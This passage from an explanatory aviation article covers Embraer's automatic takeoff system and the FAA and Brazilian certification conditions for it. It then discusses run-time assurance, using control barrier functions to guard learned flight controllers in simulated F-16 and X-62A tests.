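
| Stage | Computer | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
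| Takeoff roll | Helps limit deviations in heading | Steer along the runway centreline |
| Rotation | Raises the nose at the calculated speed and controls bank | Use that speed to check that the nose rises on time |
| Initial climb | Controls pitch, bank and direction | Monitor |

Pilots keep their hands on the control wheel, as they do in an automatic landing, according to Embraer executive Luís Carlos Affonso, whom a contributor quotes in the pilots' forum thread *Embraer Enhanced Take Off System (E²TS)*. The website Aviation for Aviators reports that the system disengages as soon as the pilot intervenes. If so, the pilot can override it with an ordinary movement of the controls, without having to find a switch. Embraer told FlightGlobal that a failure is "very improbable" and that, if one occurred, the pilot could take over safely and smoothly.

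### Where the extra performance comes from

Manufacturers must publish takeoff distances that airline pilots can achieve without exceptional skill. According to FlightGlobal's summary of Embraer's patent, they therefore usually specify one nose angle and one rate of rotation for each takeoff configuration. Differences in technique between test pilots also affect the measured distances.

Airline pilots also raise the nose at different rates during takeoff. Airbus' *A Focus on the Takeoff Rotation* tells crews to use 3 degrees per second, but flight data show that some are slower, which worsens takeoff performance. Raising the nose 9 degrees takes 3 seconds at the correct rate and 4.5 seconds at 2 degrees per second. At 140 knots, the extra 1.5 seconds uses about 110 metres of runway.

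Pilots can't make up for this by pulling harder, because the tail of a long aircraft like the E195-E2 may hit the runway. A computer that rotates the aircraft the same way every time can get closer to that limit. Air Data News' *Embraer nears certification of world's first automatic takeoff system* reports that the gain requires no extra thrust or any change to the aircraft's shape.

Airlines can use the gain to carry more passengers, cargo or fuel from short runways. Embraer estimates that the extra fuel adds 250 to 500 nautical miles of range, and about 350 from London City Airport, where the runway is about 1,500 metres long. On a long runway with no obstacles, the system adds no range.

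Auto GCAS adds a protection and leaves normal flying as it was, while Embraer's automatic takeoff system uses some of the margin that covered human variation to carry more payload. A contributor to the forum thread asks how pilots are supposed to know when to intervene if the margins are already at their minimum.

How much the pilots can do depends on the failure. If the nose does not rise at the calculated speed, they have a clear cue, and either of them can pull back. Even so, a pilot who takes two seconds to react at 140 knots uses another 144 metres, almost a tenth of London City's runway. If the nose rises too far, the pilots can do much less. At 3 degrees per second it goes 2 degrees past its target in under a second, and the tail may touch before either pilot has moved, so the software has to prevent that failure by itself.

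### What the FAA proposed

Embraer applied for US approval in December 2021. The existing rules assume that a person rotates the aircraft, so on 27 October 2026 the FAA proposed special conditions for a takeoff flown "by an automatic system, not a human being". The proposal replaces the usual allowance for differences in pilot technique with one for the largest errors to expect from the system's sensors and tolerances. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System*, lists the main requirements:

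- After an engine failure, the takeoff distance must stay within the flight manual's figure, even with those errors.
- With both engines running, the errors may lengthen the takeoff by no more than 1%.
- The system must not make the aircraft unsafe to fly, including when it is out of trim.

On a takeoff of 1,500 metres, the 1% limit allows 15 metres, which an aircraft at 140 knots covers in about 0.2 seconds. An aircraft gaining 4 knots each second therefore has to rotate within about one knot of the right speed. Few pilots could do that reliably, but the limit also makes a small error in measured airspeed matter more than it did before.

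The out-of-trim requirement covers takeoffs in which the crew has set the stabilizer wrongly beforehand. The usual elevator command would then raise the nose too slowly or too fast, and the computer would have to correct the error within a second or two.

Brazil's regulator, ANAC, adopted a similar condition on 21 September. *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff* (Charpentreau, 2026) reports that ANAC could later apply the condition to other aircraft. ANAC staff also observed crosswind tests, according to AVweb's *Embraer Automatic Takeoff System Nears Certification*. The FAA took comments on its own proposal until 27 November. Brazil's certification does not permit US airlines to use the system, and Embraer has not said when an airline will first use it.

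These performance requirements apply when the system is working normally but imperfectly. Outright failures presumably fall under the general rules that require more severe failures to be less likely. Under those rules, Embraer's confidence that a pilot can take over smoothly matters a great deal, because Boeing's safety case for MCAS relied on a similar expectation.

### Guarding a learned flight controller

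Auto GCAS works the same way whoever or whatever is flying, so it could also protect an aircraft flown by artificial intelligence. Such an aircraft might use a learned controller, a program (often a neural network) that learns its behaviour through training instead of following rules engineers wrote. The controller may fly very well, but engineers can't check what it will do in every situation.

In run-time assurance, a learned controller proposes a command, and a much simpler program tests whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying it out. If so, the program lets the command through; otherwise it changes the command or switches to a backup manoeuvre. Engineers then have to verify only the simpler program, the sensors it uses and the backup. Auto GCAS already works this way, with a human pilot, who can't be verified either, in place of the learned controller.

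Altunkaya and Özkol tested a protection of this type in a simulated F-16. Their flight controller was a conventional one, not a learned one, but the protection only needs to know the aircraft's state and the command it has received. It uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the boundary. In the simplest version, with *h* as the height above the buffer, the computer allows any command for which

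upward acceleration + *k*₁ × climb rate + *k*₀ × *h* ≥ 0.

Far above the ground, the last term is large and the pilot can fly almost any manoeuvre. As the aircraft descends, that term shrinks until only a pull-up satisfies the condition. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₀ determine how late and how sharply the aircraft must pull up. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second and its pilot does nothing.

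| *k*₁ | *k*₀ | Computer first intervenes at | Peak load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 400 m above the buffer | 2.9 g |
| 2 | 1 | 200 m above the buffer | 4.8 g |

Both settings save the aircraft, but the second takes control from the pilot two seconds later. Altunkaya and Özkol adjust the equivalent settings to the aircraft's pitch, bank and airspeed, so that the recovery is always late and sharp. Their method does not have to predict the whole flight path, which takes so much computation that most earlier designs used simplified models of the aircraft.

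A second barrier function checks the commands from the first and keeps the angle of attack, load factor and bank within limits. Without these limits, a command to avoid the ground could stall the aircraft. An earlier run-time assurance design by Molnar and colleagues combined collision avoidance with keeping the aircraft inside a permitted area, but Altunkaya and Özkol criticise it for lacking such limits.

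In 850 simulated dives from random starting conditions, the aircraft avoided the ground 849 times. That is a failure rate of about 0.1%, though with so few runs the true rate could be as high as 0.7%. Even that would greatly improve an unconscious pilot's chances. But the result is poor for a method whose main attraction is mathematical proof, which applies only while its assumptions hold. Two of those assumptions are that the aircraft can deliver the pull the computer commands and that the sensor data are correct. A false height or angle of attack would make this protection respond wrongly, as has happened with others.

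In this design the envelope protection can overrule the collision avoidance, which matches the ranking of "do no harm" above avoiding the ground. The pilot must also be able to intervene. A learned controller should not be able to override the protection, because the safety case depends on the protection prevailing. A person can still have a switch to turn the learned controller off.

The US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, carries people for this purpose. In 2026 an AI agent used data from an operational sensor to fly it through 27 intercepts of a live target in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). When AI agents flew the aircraft in practice dogfights in 2023, safety pilots aboard could switch the agent off. DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran the tests, reported that the pilots never had to do so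 during the dogfights.
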